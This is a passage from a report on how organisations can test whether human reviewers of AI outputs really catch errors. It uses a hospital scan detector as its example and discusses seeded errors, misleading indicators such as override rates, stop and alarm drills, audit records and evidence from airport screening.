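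*AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a real case of the same problem. Researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute asked 416 people to check an AI system's answers. People were 62.5% accurate overall when working alone, and 61.7% or 64.5% accurate with an AI assistant, depending on which one they used. But the share of the AI system's mistakes that they caught fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with assistance.

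The readings without AI also help explain individual failures. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, an AI model and the pathologists using it both misdiagnosed 19 cancer slides, which came from only six cases. In four of those cases, pathologists reading without the model recognised the cancer, so the cancer was not simply too hard to see.

### Why common indicators mislead

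An organisation that doesn't run such tests may point to its override rate instead. Suppose the hospital's reviewers override 1% of 10,000 outputs. At least three explanations fit:

| | System errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Total overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent system, attentive reviewers | 100 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Invented detector, inattentive reviewers | 525 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
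| Invented detector, random overrides | 525 | 5 | 95 | 100 |

A higher correction rate does not prove that human oversight works better, since reviewers may be overturning correct outputs. For this reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases.

In the example, specialists could reread all 100 overrides and a random 300 of the 9,900 outputs that reviewers accepted. From the overrides, they could identify the reviewers who overrode at random, since only five of those 100 overrides were right. From the accepted outputs, they could identify the inattentive reviewers, since the sample would contain about 13 errors, compared with probably none for the excellent system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Most of the 13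 errors would be false alerts, though, so seeding is still the better way to test for missed bleeds.

Other indicators have similar faults:

- **Agreement between reviewers.** Two radiologists who both copy the detector agree every time.
- **Confidence.** In the first round of *Looks Fine to Me*, participants rated their confidence at 4.30 out of 5 on average when they had fixed a hidden defect and 4.12 when they had not.
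- **Activity.** Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who did not, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. The rate of keystrokes did not distinguish the two groups, so software that counted them would reveal little.
- **Time.** *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites military officers who approved an AI system's targeting outputs in as little as 20 seconds. Such speed is a warning sign, but a long review proves little if the scan was open while the radiologist answered the phone.

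Review time is more useful when combined with a record of what the reviewer opened, such as the patient's earlier scans. Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked may also help, if the hospital compares each person's answers only with that person's other answers. In the coding study, sixteen participants each fixed one hidden defect and missed another. They rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the defect they fixed.

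### Drills for the rest of the chain

Catching an error helps only if the correction reaches the final document. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had removed fabricated authorities from an AI-generated draft, but the court had received the uncorrected version. When a radiologist catches a seeded error, the hospital should therefore check that the correction appears in the final test report. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an approval queue that its author built to reserve certain decisions for people. The queue failed an audit because its existence did not show that those people had any power over the outcome.

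Drills can test the other links:

| Drill | Procedure | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | At night, ask the radiologist on duty to stop the detector without help | No new flags after five minutes, and "not analysed" on every screen |
| Fallback | Hold the detector-free shift described earlier | No urgent scan waits more than 30 minutes |
| Alarm | Add 25 fictitious misses to a copy of the monthly count, which takes it past the alarm level of 70 | The safety officer responds within a day, and the clinical lead records a decision within two |

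In the alarm drill, the assessor notes when the signal appeared, when someone saw it, who decided what to do and when the change would have taken effect. This may reveal, for instance, that the alarm goes to the inbox of someone who has left the organisation. The assessor can also trace a past alarm through the same stages, which shows what staff did when they were not expecting a test.

Drills are a good way to find faults, but they provide only weak evidence that oversight is reliable. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

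Reviewers may also report that an AI system has got worse, but relying on them to do so may be unreliable. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI system whose reliability the researchers cut in steps from 90% to zero. Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that it had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last stage, physicians who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the answer first. The trial covered one laboratory task and a far more abrupt failure than most, but it is a reason to also test whether reviewers report a decline. The hospital could do so with archived scans and a deliberately weakened detector.

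### Records an auditor should ask for

| Record | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Rota and workload | Some shifts have no trained reviewer, or the workload leaves seconds per case |
| Case log with the output, software version, reviewer's action, time, reason and any later correction | It contains only overrides, or staff can alter it afterwards |
| Seeded-error results by reviewer and type of error | There are no clean cases, or everyone scores 100% on easy errors |
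| Rereadings of accepted outputs | Reviewers check their own decisions |
| Instructions on overriding, and staff targets | Overrides need a manager's permission, or targets reward only speed |
| Training records | They show attendance but no practice on known errors |
| Drill reports | Every drill took place in the daytime, or nobody fixed the faults it found |
| Alarms and incidents | Staff closed alarms without recording a decision |
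| Complaints and appeals | There are none because people don't know how to complain, or the original reviewer decides the appeal |
| System changes | The software changed but nobody tested the oversight again |

Instructions and targets can make human review ineffective even when the formal procedure appears sound. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes software that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits, but their targets rewarded issuing more of them.

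### Field use and objections

In the field, seeded errors are best established in airport security, where software projects stored images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Many countries require this practice. Screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

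Published results from people overseeing AI systems in live use are much harder to find for 2025 and 2026. The EDPS checklist recommends seeded anomalies but reports no results from institutions that use them. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command, described earlier, came close to providing such results but did not take place in live work.

The work involved may be part of the reason. Ten seeded scans a month take only half an hour to read, but specialists must first choose and confirm them, and somebody has to build the safeguards. A clinic that could manage only two a month would need two and a half years to reach 59. Small deployers could pool their results or rely partly on a trial conducted by the provider, as long as they check that their staff and working conditions are similar to those at the other test sites.

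Staff may reasonably object to being tested in secret, especially if they could lose their jobs over a bad result. The hospital can tell them that it seeds errors, without saying when, and let each person see their own results. Ten cases are too few to justify discipline, so a low score should lead to more test cases and perhaps training. There is also little reason to monitor reviewers' eye movements, heart activity or breathing. *Looks Fine to Me* recorded all three and found no reliable sign of whether participants had fixed a hidden defect.

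Good evidence supports the objection that tests are artificial. Screeners judged that 34% of the projected airport images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% for those projected onto bags, so careful preparation can probably remove much of the problem. The hospital can ask radiologists outside the trial to guess which scans are seeded, and replace any they recognise. It can also have specialists reread a random sample of ordinary scans. If reviewers catch 70% of seeded errors but only 50% of the real ones in that sample, the hospital should plan around the lower figure, while allowing for its uncertainty, since the sample will contain few real errors.
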